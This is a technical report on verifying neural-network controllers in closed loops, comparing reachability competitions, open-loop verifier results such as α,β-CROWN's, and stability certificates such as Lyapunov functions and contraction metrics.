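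The cruise control has a much larger margin. The car starts 79 to 100 m behind the one in front and needs a gap of about 52 m at its starting speed. This leaves room for a loose over-approximation, which may explain why the simple sets in immrax were enough.

The airplane has the most inputs and outputs in the competition, but its results are weak evidence of how well tools handle them, because falsifying a specification takes only one bad trajectory, which is far easier to compute than a whole set. JuliaReach started from the highest value in every dimension of the initial set and found a violation within seven control steps. The specification limits three angles to between −1 and 1 radian, and the initial set already extends to 1 radian in all three, so some starting states have no margin. The violation doesn't show how the controller behaves from the rest of the set, so the competition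 contains no proof for a policy with six outputs.

### How much a verdict covers

Manganaris and colleagues describe reachability analysis as a way to check a restricted set of behaviours, because checking all of them is infeasible. The competition problems often restrict behaviours severely by allowing only a small range of starting states. In the attitude problem, each of the six states starts within an interval 0.01 wide. In the two TORA problems with smaller networks, the intervals are 0.02 to 0.03 wide.

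The drone's position and velocity have a much larger initial range, 0.4 in either direction along each axis, but its three angles and three rotation rates all start at exactly zero. The proof therefore applies only to a drone that starts level and not rotating, and doesn't cover a starting tilt of even one degree. The specification also concerns only altitude, so a drone that climbed correctly while drifting sideways would satisfy it.

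For the simple car, the initial set is a square 0.05 units wide, with headings that differ by at most 0.01 radians and speeds that differ by at most 0.01. Extending the guarantee to an area of 10 by 10 units and any heading, with the same narrow range of speeds, would take about 25 million sets of this size (200 × 200 × 628). At eight seconds per set, CORA would need more than six years on the competition server. This is only a rough indication of how little of normal use one result covers, since larger sets might work in places and the policy might fail from some of the new positions.

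Most of the problems also leave out disturbances. The car's only disturbance is an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front always brakes with the same command. A proof about these models doesn't cover gusts of wind, worn brakes or a driver who brakes harder.

### Larger results outside the competition

In 2025 and 2026, other teams published proofs that cover more control steps or larger networks, but each proof relies on a simplification to make the problem tractable.

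In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verified that a twelve-state drone avoids a spherical obstacle while following a path from a diffusion model, a type of generative network. The verification covered 100 control steps, twice as many as in the competition, and took about 36 minutes. The diffusion model is far too large to verify, so the proof treats its path as a fixed list of points. The only network in the verified loop is a separate policy that steers the drone along these points. It has two hidden layers of eight neurons each, a twelfth as many neurons as the competition's drone policy.

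The network is small enough that all 100 steps can practically be treated as one symbolic calculation, without enclosing the reachable states in a new box after each step. The plant also moves in discrete steps of 0.05 seconds, so there is no need to enclose its motion between readings. These choices limit the proof to one path and to the moments when the policy acts, so each new path from the diffusion model needs a new proof.

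Nath and colleagues also tested larger networks in the loop. These imitated the expert's trajectories better but were harder to verify, because the computed set of reachable states grew even though the true set shrank. For a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated trajectories stayed bounded.

The tests include a physical wheeled robot, which used a policy with two layers of eight neurons and stayed within its computed set during the runs. In another test, a million random simulations of a drone restricted to a vertical plane found seven collisions. The computed set overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger without relying on random sampling, although the overlap alone would not have proved that a collision was possible.

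Akinwande and colleagues also used discrete time for CLIPPER, a tool that runs mainly on a graphics processor. It splits sets of states partway through the horizon as well as at the start, and can split on neurons. They tested it on twelve controllers from the competition's collection and report that it "solves" ten. CLIPPER verified six of these. The other four have specifications that appear not to hold in discrete time, and for them the tool only had to compute the reachable sets.

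CLIPPER followed the twelve states and six commands of the airplane, one of the four, through all 20 steps in 14.6 seconds. A tool can therefore compute sets for this loop, even though there is no true specification to prove. But neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools in the comparison verified the drone or the spacecraft in discrete time. CORA failed on the drone in this comparison but succeeded on it in the competition, and Akinwande and colleagues caution that results don't automatically carry over between continuous and discrete time.

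In their tests, most of the error that mattered came from approximating the plant, which also suggests that the networks were not the main obstacle. CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how much it will tighten the result, and it never chose to split a neuron on these problems. In an initial pass over the simple car's network, only seven of the 500 neurons could receive inputs of either sign.

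Discrete time can change the plant enough to reverse a verdict. Akinwande and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes that each state keeps changing at its current rate for the whole control step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + δ·f(x(k), u(k)).

The cart in the TORA problem oscillates on a spring without friction. Apart from the small effect of the rotating weight, its true amplitude is constant, but Euler's method multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²) at each step of length δ. With δ = 0.5 seconds, the amplitude roughly triples over ten steps. This probably explains why the sigmoid and tanh controllers, which three or more tools verified in continuous time, miss their goal in the discrete version.

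The same calculation casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six proofs. For TORA's ReLU controller, Akinwande and colleagues list δ = 1 second and require every state to stay between −2 and 2. Starting from the centre of the initial set, Euler's method gives cart positions of 0.65, 0, −1.33 and −2.65. The cart leaves the permitted range at the third step, before the policy's first command can affect its position. The "verified" result therefore can't be right for the listed parameters, though the experiment may have used a shorter step.

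Tools can verify larger networks when the plant is simple. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system in which a convolutional network, a type suited to images, decides how hard to brake. The plant is linear and has two states, distance to the obstacle and speed. A second network replaces the camera by generating an image from the distance and four small random inputs, so the verified calculation includes both networks.

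In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak divided this system's whole operating range, distances from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 30, into 10,000 cells. They found failures in some cells by simulation and proved others safe by propagating bounds through up to three consecutive control steps. For the version with 20 decisions per second, 3,868 cells, or 38.7% of the range, remained undecided.

CLIPPER handles these remaining cells. It doesn't need to analyse the network for some of them, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. For others, it tracks the set of possible states until the speed reaches zero. The experiments took 120 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The grid can cover the full operating range because the car has only two state variables. With the same 100 intervals per variable, a grid for the twelve-state drone would have 10²⁴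 cells.

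## Why can far larger networks be verified outside a control loop?

Four tools, each running on a single graphics processor, can prove properties of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. VGG-16 has 138 million weights and biases, about 6,600 times as many as TORA's ReLU controller, the largest policy by this count that a tool verified from a full initial set in the ARCH competition. The tools' task is open-loop, meaning the network's output doesn't affect any later input.

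### The 2026 open-loop competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared open-loop verifiers in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, and each problem had a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Every benchmark counted equally towards the final score.

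The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 94% of the problems. It had also won the previous round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

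The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the largest networks and on three small ones. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary, and "solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
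| cGAN (generated road images) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
| TLL (artificial test functions) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
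| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| LSNC (stability of a flying robot) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |

Many of the image proofs cover only tiny changes to one picture. In the ViT problems, each colour value may change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. A proof guarantees that no such change alters the network's answer, but only for that picture. The MetaRoom problems allow camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. The VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values of a photograph at once, but Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems also start from single test images.

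α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks and removed pictures that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the percentages are for problems that are harder than average. Tuning, on the other hand, can raise the percentages. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them, whereas most users run a tool without tuning it. In the paper's own tests on 79 image classifiers, no single verifier was best on every problem.

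The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this result needs particular caution. The benchmark's developers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly reveal false proofs. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

### How α,β-CROWN works

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. Its answer stays the same as long as the correct class scores higher than every other class, so the verifier has to prove that the correct class's score minus each other class's score, called a margin, is positive for all permitted inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* expresses this in a general form, as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box.

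The tool first searches for a counterexample by moving many trial inputs in the direction that lowers F. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound on F with CROWN's backward method, which replaces each activation function with linear bounds. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, these are

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

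The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. The lower line passes through zero, and the tool can choose its slope α. To see why the choice matters, take a network with two neurons and the margin

F(x) = 0.2 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between −1 and 3.

Its true minimum is 0.2, so the property holds. To bound F from below, the tool needs the lower line for the first neuron and, because of the minus sign, the upper line for the second. The second neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, which gives the upper line 0.5x + 0.5. Substituting both lines gives

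F(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − (0.5x + 0.5) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.3.

This bound falls to −1.8 at x = 3 with α = 0, and to −0.8 at x = −1 with α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives −0.3 everywhere. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes for many neurons together, using gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation like the one used to train networks.

Even the best slope leaves the bound negative here, so the tool uses branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Suppose it splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, x is at most 1 and F(x) = 0.2 + max(0, x), so the slope α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.2. If the neuron is active, x is at least 1, both neurons are linear, and F(x) is exactly 1.2. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property for the whole range.

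With a single input, splitting this neuron is the same as cutting the input range at 1, but in larger networks the two kinds of split differ. Cutting an input range produces smaller boxes, which works well for a handful of inputs but not for thousands of pixels. One rule for choosing which input to cut multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of the bound's slope in that direction and picks the input with the largest product. Fixing the sign of a neuron instead adds a condition on a weighted sum of earlier values, so the permitted inputs no longer form a box. The β in the tool's name refers to a technique for including such conditions in the bounds.

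Computing one set of linear bounds takes about as much work as a backward pass in training. The parts produced by splitting are independent, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once. In 2025 the developers added a step that discards the regions of a part where the tool has already ruled out a violation. They say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this can cut the running time on stability problems by more than half.

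Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple uses a similar counterexample search and the same optimised bounds, but never splits. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The difference in proofs somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out problems that its method would solve.

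### What changes inside a loop

An open-loop proof can tolerate loose bounds. In the example, a lower bound of 0.01 would have been as good as 0.2, because only the sign matters. In a closed loop, any excess width carries over to the next step. If each step made the computed set 1% too wide, the set would be 145 times too wide after the cart's 500 steps. At 5% per step, the factor would be about 39 billion. A loop that contracts strongly enough can shrink some of this error. But a wider set also leaves more neurons whose input can have either sign, which loosens the bounds at the next step.

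FABRIC's symbolic blocks treat several steps as one problem, and a tool can do the same for the whole horizon. If g(x) = f(x, N(x)) is one step of the loop in discrete time, the state after three steps is g(g(g(x))). α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from operations it supports, including this one. For T steps, the function contains T copies of the network, each followed by a copy of the plant equations.

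Unrolling the loop makes a small policy very deep. The drone policy from the ARCH competition has three hidden layers and 192 neurons. Over 50 control steps, that becomes 150 hidden layers and 9,600 neurons, with the drone's equations applied 50 times in between. The larger CIFAR-100 network has only 21 convolutional and linear layers. König and colleagues explain that linear bounds become looser with each layer because they depend on the previous layer's bounds.

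The work also grows faster than the number of steps. To approximate a neuron, the tool needs the range of its input, and the most accurate standard method computes that range with a separate backward pass to the initial set. For a neuron in the fiftieth step, that pass goes through 50 copies of the loop. Fifty steps therefore take about 1,275 times the work of one step (1 + 2 + … + 50), and 500 steps take about 125,000 times the work of one. These figures are operation counts before any splitting, not measured running times. Drawing a new box every few steps, as FABRIC does, reduces the work but brings back some wrapping.

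Control problems also involve a wider range of inputs. Across a set of nearly identical pictures, many neurons keep a fixed sign, so much of the network is linear. A policy has to work wherever the machine may be, and the set of possible states can shift and change shape as the machine moves. The narrow initial sets in the ARCH competition reduce this difficulty.

Controllers have few inputs, which makes input splitting practical. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems for the ACAS Xu networks, which each have 300 neurons and five inputs. However, these problems cover only the advice from a single pass, not where the aircraft end up after following it.

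The plant adds nonlinear functions of its own. A ReLU network is exactly linear once a tool has fixed the sign of every neuron, so a finite number of splits removes the approximation error. But a sine or a product of two variables never becomes exactly linear, however small the box. α,β-CROWN bounds sines with tangents and lines that join points on the curve, and it bounds products with standard linear bounds. If one factor can vary by r on either side of its midpoint and the other by s, each of the product bounds is off by r × s at the centre of the box.

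The cart equations contain the product of the command u and cos x₃. While the pole stays within 0.1 radians of upright, the cosine lies between 0.995 and 1, so r is only 0.0025 and the product is almost linear in u. If the pole could point in any direction, r would be 1 and the error would be 400 times as large for the same range of commands. Such plant errors can be larger than those from the network, as they were in the CLIPPER tests.

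### What complexity theory explains

Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete. A tool can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU shows why verifying ReLU networks can be hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables and turned each one into a ReLU network with one input per variable. A condition such as "a or b or not c" can become the neuron max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The property can exclude values between 0 and 1 by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be at most zero for each input x, because on the interval from 0 to 1 this is true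 only at the endpoints. The network then has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every formula of this kind.

α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of these problems. NP-completeness describes how the hardest cases may grow with size, and particular networks can be much easier. It also doesn't explain the gap between open and closed loops, because it applies to both. With a linear plant in discrete time, T control steps of a ReLU policy form a larger ReLU network, so the problem stays in the same class.

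A more basic limit applies when the horizon is unlimited. A closed loop with nonlinear continuous dynamics can simulate a computer, with the state as its memory and each control step carrying out one instruction. A method that could always determine whether such a loop ever reaches an unsafe state could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs. The general problem is therefore undecidable, and no tool can be both sound and complete for all such systems, even with unlimited computing time.

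This doesn't rule out proofs for particular controllers, and the ARCH problems have fixed horizons. A more immediate difficulty for those problems is that most nonlinear differential equations have no exact solution formula, so tools have to enclose the solutions.

### Is network size the bottleneck?

The results for PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, suggest that size alone does not determine whether a network can be verified. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties but none of the 68 true properties in the LSNC benchmark, whose network has 275 weights and biases according to Ladner and colleagues. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of those 68. The LSNC problems encode a stability condition over a region of states, and the network includes an approximation of the robot's motion as well as the controller. The VGG-16 problems only concern changes to the pixels of one photograph.

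The networks in the TLL benchmark are easier to verify than their parameter count suggests. They have up to 67 million weights and biases, and the properties cover the whole square of inputs from −2 to 2 in both dimensions, yet α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 32 problems. Each network has only two inputs and combines at most 64 linear functions, and many of the weights are zero because of the way the networks were converted to a standard format.

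Size does matter in a comparison that holds more of the other factors fixed. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with 10,000 test pictures for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The networks came in pairs, one standard and one wider:

| Pictures and largest permitted change | Undecided, standard network | Undecided, wider network |
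|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network roughly doubled the share of undecided cases in two pairs and made no difference in the third. For CIFAR-10, the larger permitted change left fewer cases undecided, probably because training for that change produced networks with simpler behaviour. These networks also classified fewer pictures correctly, about 57% in their original form, compared with about 84% for the networks trained for the smaller change.

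The number of neurons whose sign can vary over the input set is often a better guide to how hard a network is to verify than the total number of neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark deliberately changes this number by rewriting a network to compute the same function with fewer fixed-sign neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

In a control loop, each undecided neuron in the policy can add error at every step. That may be why the computed set grew without limit for Nath and colleagues' policy, which has three layers of 256 neurons and is small by VNN-COMP standards. We can't tell from the competition how large a policy could be before the set grows this way, because none of the competition's large networks has to control a plant over many steps.

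## Can a stability certificate replace step-by-step reachability?

Reachability tools follow a set of states through every control step, so their computation and error can grow with the number of steps. A stability certificate avoids this growth because it is a function whose behaviour over a single step, if proved everywhere in a region, establishes stability at all later steps.

### A function that falls at every step

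The best-known certificate is the Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. It works like a measure of energy that the closed loop keeps losing until it comes to rest at an equilibrium x\*, such as a drone hovering in place. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use plants in discrete time, with plant f and policy N. They look for a function V and a region S around x\* such that

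V(x\*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,

V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a fixed positive number. If the loop also never leaves S, the third condition applies again at every step, so after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls below a millionth of that value within 132 steps. Every trajectory from S therefore converges to x\*. The full set of starting states that converge is the **region of attraction**, and S is a certified part of it.

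Yang and colleagues keep the loop inside S by defining S as all states in a box B where V is below some level ρ. V falls at each step, so it is still below ρ at the next state, and the tool only has to check that this state is in B.

The two-neuron controller that halves x at every step has the Lyapunov function V(x) = x². Even separate intervals, the crudest method, can prove that V falls. For states between two positive numbers a and b, they bound the next state above by 1.2b − 0.7a, which is smaller than a if b is less than about 1.42 times a. Twenty such pieces cover the range from 0.001 to 1, and another twenty cover the negative side. These 40 pieces give a guarantee with no time limit, whereas the same method required about 613 pieces to keep the reachable set from growing over ten steps.

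Two other certificates use the same principle. A **barrier function** separates the initial set from the unsafe states, and proving that no step can cross between them shows that the system stays safe, even if it never settles. A **contraction metric** is a distance measure under which any two trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate, so a machine can follow a moving target instead of returning to one point.

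### One query for the whole horizon

A network verifier can treat the third condition as a single function to bound. The policy computes a command from the state, the plant equations compute the next state from the current state and the command, and V is evaluated at that next state. The verifier then subtracts (1 − κ)·V(x) and tries to prove that the difference is never positive. The function contains the policy only once, however long the machine will run. The competition's drone policy would contribute three hidden layers to it, compared with 150 when a tool unrolls 50 control steps.

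The verifier α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but the region S has a curved boundary that depends on V. Yang and colleagues solve this by asking it to prove that every state in B meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the certified region.
- V falls by the required share, and the next state is still in B.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues show how much this can leave out, using a two-state loop that shrinks every state by 10% per step. With V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and a square box, the earlier method certifies only the circle inside the square, while theirs certifies the whole square. The difference grows with the number of states, and in six dimensions the cube has about 12 times the volume of the ball inside it. The earlier requirement also made training harder. For a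 six-state drone, Yang and colleagues could always find states that violated it.

V can take several forms. Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function or a small network with an added distance term, both positive away from x\* by construction. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) build V from networks with more structure, including one type that always stays between two chosen quadratics. They leave only the decrease condition to a solver for mixed-integer problems like those in FABRIC. After a successful proof, they extend the verified box outward in rings without retraining. They tested this on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

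### Close to the equilibrium

The 40-piece proof leaves out the interval from −0.001 to 0.001, and smaller pieces can't close this gap. For states between 0 and b, separate intervals allow V to be as large as 1.44b² after the step and as small as 0 before it, so they can't prove a decrease, however small b is. More accurate bounds reduce this problem, but at the equilibrium V is zero both before and after a step, which leaves no margin for error.

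*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* handles this in its basic example by letting V rise by up to a millionth. Yang and colleagues changed the tool's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium. Another option is to leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that the check then no longer proves convergence to the equilibrium.

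In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) leave out the region where V is at most c₁. They prove that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and a higher level c₂, and that no trajectory can escape through the sides of the verified box. Every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ therefore enters the inner region in finite time and stays there, which is enough for most machines if that region is small. According to Li and colleagues, the verification by Yang and colleagues left out a small box around the equilibrium, without a comparable guarantee inside it.

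A machine subject to disturbances can't settle at a single point. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore require V to decrease whenever the state is outside a small ball around the equilibrium, for every disturbance up to a known size, which may depend on the state. This proves that the state eventually stays within a fixed distance of the equilibrium. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a cart and pole, a drone and a robot arm. The method accounts for disturbances, which most of the ARCH competition's problems lack, but the proof still depends on a correct limit for the disturbance.

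### Training for the proof

Yang and colleagues train the policy and V together. They use a gradient-based search to find states that violate the conditions, then adjust both functions to remove the violations. They run the slower formal proof only at the end. In their largest test, a drone moves in a vertical plane and measures its distance to the ground with a lidar sensor. The proof covers eight state variables, four for the drone and four for the error in a second network's estimate of them. The policy and the estimator each have only two layers of eight neurons, yet verification took 8.9 hours.

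Even when a search finds no violations, a policy can be hard to verify because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CT-BaB, a method that uses the bounds in training. CT-BaB divides the state box into smaller boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to lower it. It keeps splitting the boxes that remain unproved, then passes the final list to the verifier, α,β-CROWN, which can start from those boxes instead of repeating the splitting.

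The next table compares the two methods on models of the same architecture. "Volume" is the size of the certified region, in units that differ between systems. The last two columns apply only to CT-BaB. "Share" is the fraction of the searched box that was certified, calculated from the published dimensions, and "extra boxes" is the number of boxes the verifier processed after loading the list from training.

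| System | States | Yang and colleagues: time, volume | CT-BaB: time, volume | Share | Extra boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% | 12 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8.4% | 17,940 |
| Vertical take-off drone | 6 | – | 16 s, 47 | 0.9% | 41 million |
| Planar drone, full state known | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1.0% | 154 million |
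| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 2.7 billion |

CT-BaB moves some of the work from verification to training. For the six-state planar drone, training took 1.5 hours instead of eight minutes, so total time rose slightly. For the lidar drone, total time fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. The verifier needed to load the boxes from training in that case; without them, it ran for 12 hours and did not finish.

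Shi and colleagues report a region 164 times as large by volume for the lidar drone, but in eight dimensions that makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Similarly, a small share in the table doesn't necessarily mean that the region is narrow, because a ball that just fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

These proofs also use discrete-time models of the plant, with steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, and don't cover what happens between steps. Most of the models use Euler's method, which reversed verdicts for the TORA cart in the CLIPPER tests, although those tests used much longer steps.

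### Large regions with partial proofs

Li and colleagues work in continuous time and report much larger regions of attraction. Their training is based on Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. In the first stage, they train V towards such a function, sample states from both sides of the estimated edge, and enlarge the training box when converging trajectories pass outside it. In the second stage, they search for the remaining violations and remove them.

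For the cart and pole, the certified region has about 330 times the volume of the one CT-BaB produced in the researchers' own runs, and is roughly 4.3 times as wide in each direction. α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours to verify it. On systems with two states, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver often used in earlier work, took between two minutes and 11 hours.

The largest gains don't have full proofs. For the six-state planar drone, Li and colleagues report a region about 150,000 times the volume of the CT-BaB result, but they checked the decrease condition only with a gradient-based search, which found no violation. They did prove that trajectories can't leave one level set of V, which took 58 hours, but that alone doesn't show that the drone returns to hovering.

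Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories of a 12-state drone, and all converged. But longer searches often found states where the candidate certificate V doesn't fall, so V is not a valid certificate for this drone, even though the policy may be stable. They attribute the difficulty of the formal proofs to the continuous-time condition, which multiplies the slope of V by the plant's motion. Linear bounds on such products are loose.

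A certificate proved for continuous feedback also may not hold when a digital controller keeps each command fixed between updates. In the earlier example, where held commands turn x into −1.5x at each step, V(x) = x² always falls under continuous feedback but more than doubles at every step of the digital controller.

### Contraction with ten states

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a contraction metric to certify a neural controller for a drone with ten states: three position coordinates, three velocity components, thrust and three angles. One network computes the policy and another the metric, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

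Two trajectories approach each other if a 10 × 10 matrix, calculated from the metric and the closed loop, stretches no direction. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the matrix's 100 entries. Checking every combination of upper and lower limits would mean testing 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, more than 10³⁰. A 1994 theorem by Jiri Rohn reduces the number to 2ⁿ for n states, or 1,024 here. The number still doubles with each added state, but 12 states would need only 4,096 checks per box.

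The way the condition is written affects its bounds, because the dependency problem occurs here too. In a one-state example, Harapanahalli and colleagues write the same quantity in two ways. Interval arithmetic bounds the first between −5.75 and 1.5 and the second between −5 and 0, so only the second proves that the quantity is never positive.

The certified region extends 10 metres from the centre along each axis and allows speeds up to 5 m/s per axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. Training and certification together took 582 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, after 62 seconds of compilation. This was probably fast partly because only thrust, roll and pitch enter the plant's equations nonlinearly, and Harapanahalli and colleagues had to split the region along just two dimensions, into 100 boxes. The policy also directly sets the rates at which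 the angles change, so the model leaves out the rotational inertia that the competition's 12-state drone includes.

The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. It holds only while the trajectories, and the shortest paths between them in the learned metric, stay inside the region. The proof doesn't ensure this for every starting state, and some simulated trajectories left the region before returning. The method also doesn't enforce the command limits that real motors have.

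Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple condition that ensures a trajectory stays inside the region. It relies on the metric stretching ordinary distances by a factor between 1 and √50, or about 7.1. For a drone that should hover level at the centre, the nearest edge of the region is a tilt of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians. The condition therefore covers starting states whose combined deviation from that hover, in metres, metres per second and radians, is at most about 0.055 (0.39 ÷ 7.1). The true safe range may be larger, but calculating it requires searching for shortest paths in the learned metric.

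### Certificates in the verification competition

VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. One of them, LSNC-ReLU, is the six-state stability benchmark listed as LSNC in the earlier results, where only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any true properties. Its network approximates the robot's motion, so a proof applies to the robot's actual equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

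The cersyve benchmark concerns safety rather than convergence. A learned function defines a set of states, and the verifier has to show that the set contains no unsafe state and that the controlled system can't leave it. As with LSNC-ReLU, open-loop verifiers can be applied because they only have to check a single step.

### The cost that remains

Certificates remove the time horizon from the calculation but have not raised the number of states that tools can handle. Among these results, the largest complete Lyapunov proof is for a system with eight states and the contraction result is for one with ten, while CORA and CROWN-Reach verified a 12-state drone by reachability. But the drone's initial set had no width in six of its 12 dimensions. A region of attraction must have some width in every dimension, so verifying one means covering far more combinations of states. Shi et al. and Yang et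 al. both name the number of dimensions as a main limit of their methods.

The networks are small as well. The Lyapunov policies for the planar drones have 16 neurons, compared with 192 for the competition's drone. The teams chose these networks together with the certificates and had no need for larger ones, so their size doesn't show how large a policy the method could handle.

That choice is the main obstacle for policies that already run on machines. In all of these results, the policy and certificate were trained together, so either could be changed after a failed proof. With a fixed policy, only V can change. Wei and colleagues note that theorems guarantee that many stable systems have a Lyapunov function, but usually don't show how to construct one. A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the policy is unstable, the chosen form of V is too simple, or the verifier's bounds are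 too loose.

Even joint training often fails. When Li and colleagues ran CT-BaB on the cart-pole system from five random starting points, only one run produced a verified result. Their own method succeeded in all five, but when they left out its first stage, no run passed even the simulation test. An engineer who already has a working controller can't rely on this kind of retraining without changing that controller.

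## How large and how fast are learned controllers on real hardware?

Researchers trained the networks in these stability proofs with verification in mind, but learned policies that run physical machines also have to work from whatever the sensors measure and finish each calculation before the next command is due.

Several well-described examples come from tokamaks, which use magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes it unstable, so a small displacement up or down grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it, often within milliseconds. Some learned policies command the coil voltages directly. Others set targets, such as heating power or coil currents, for a conventional controller to reach.

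### Policies that drive the coils directly

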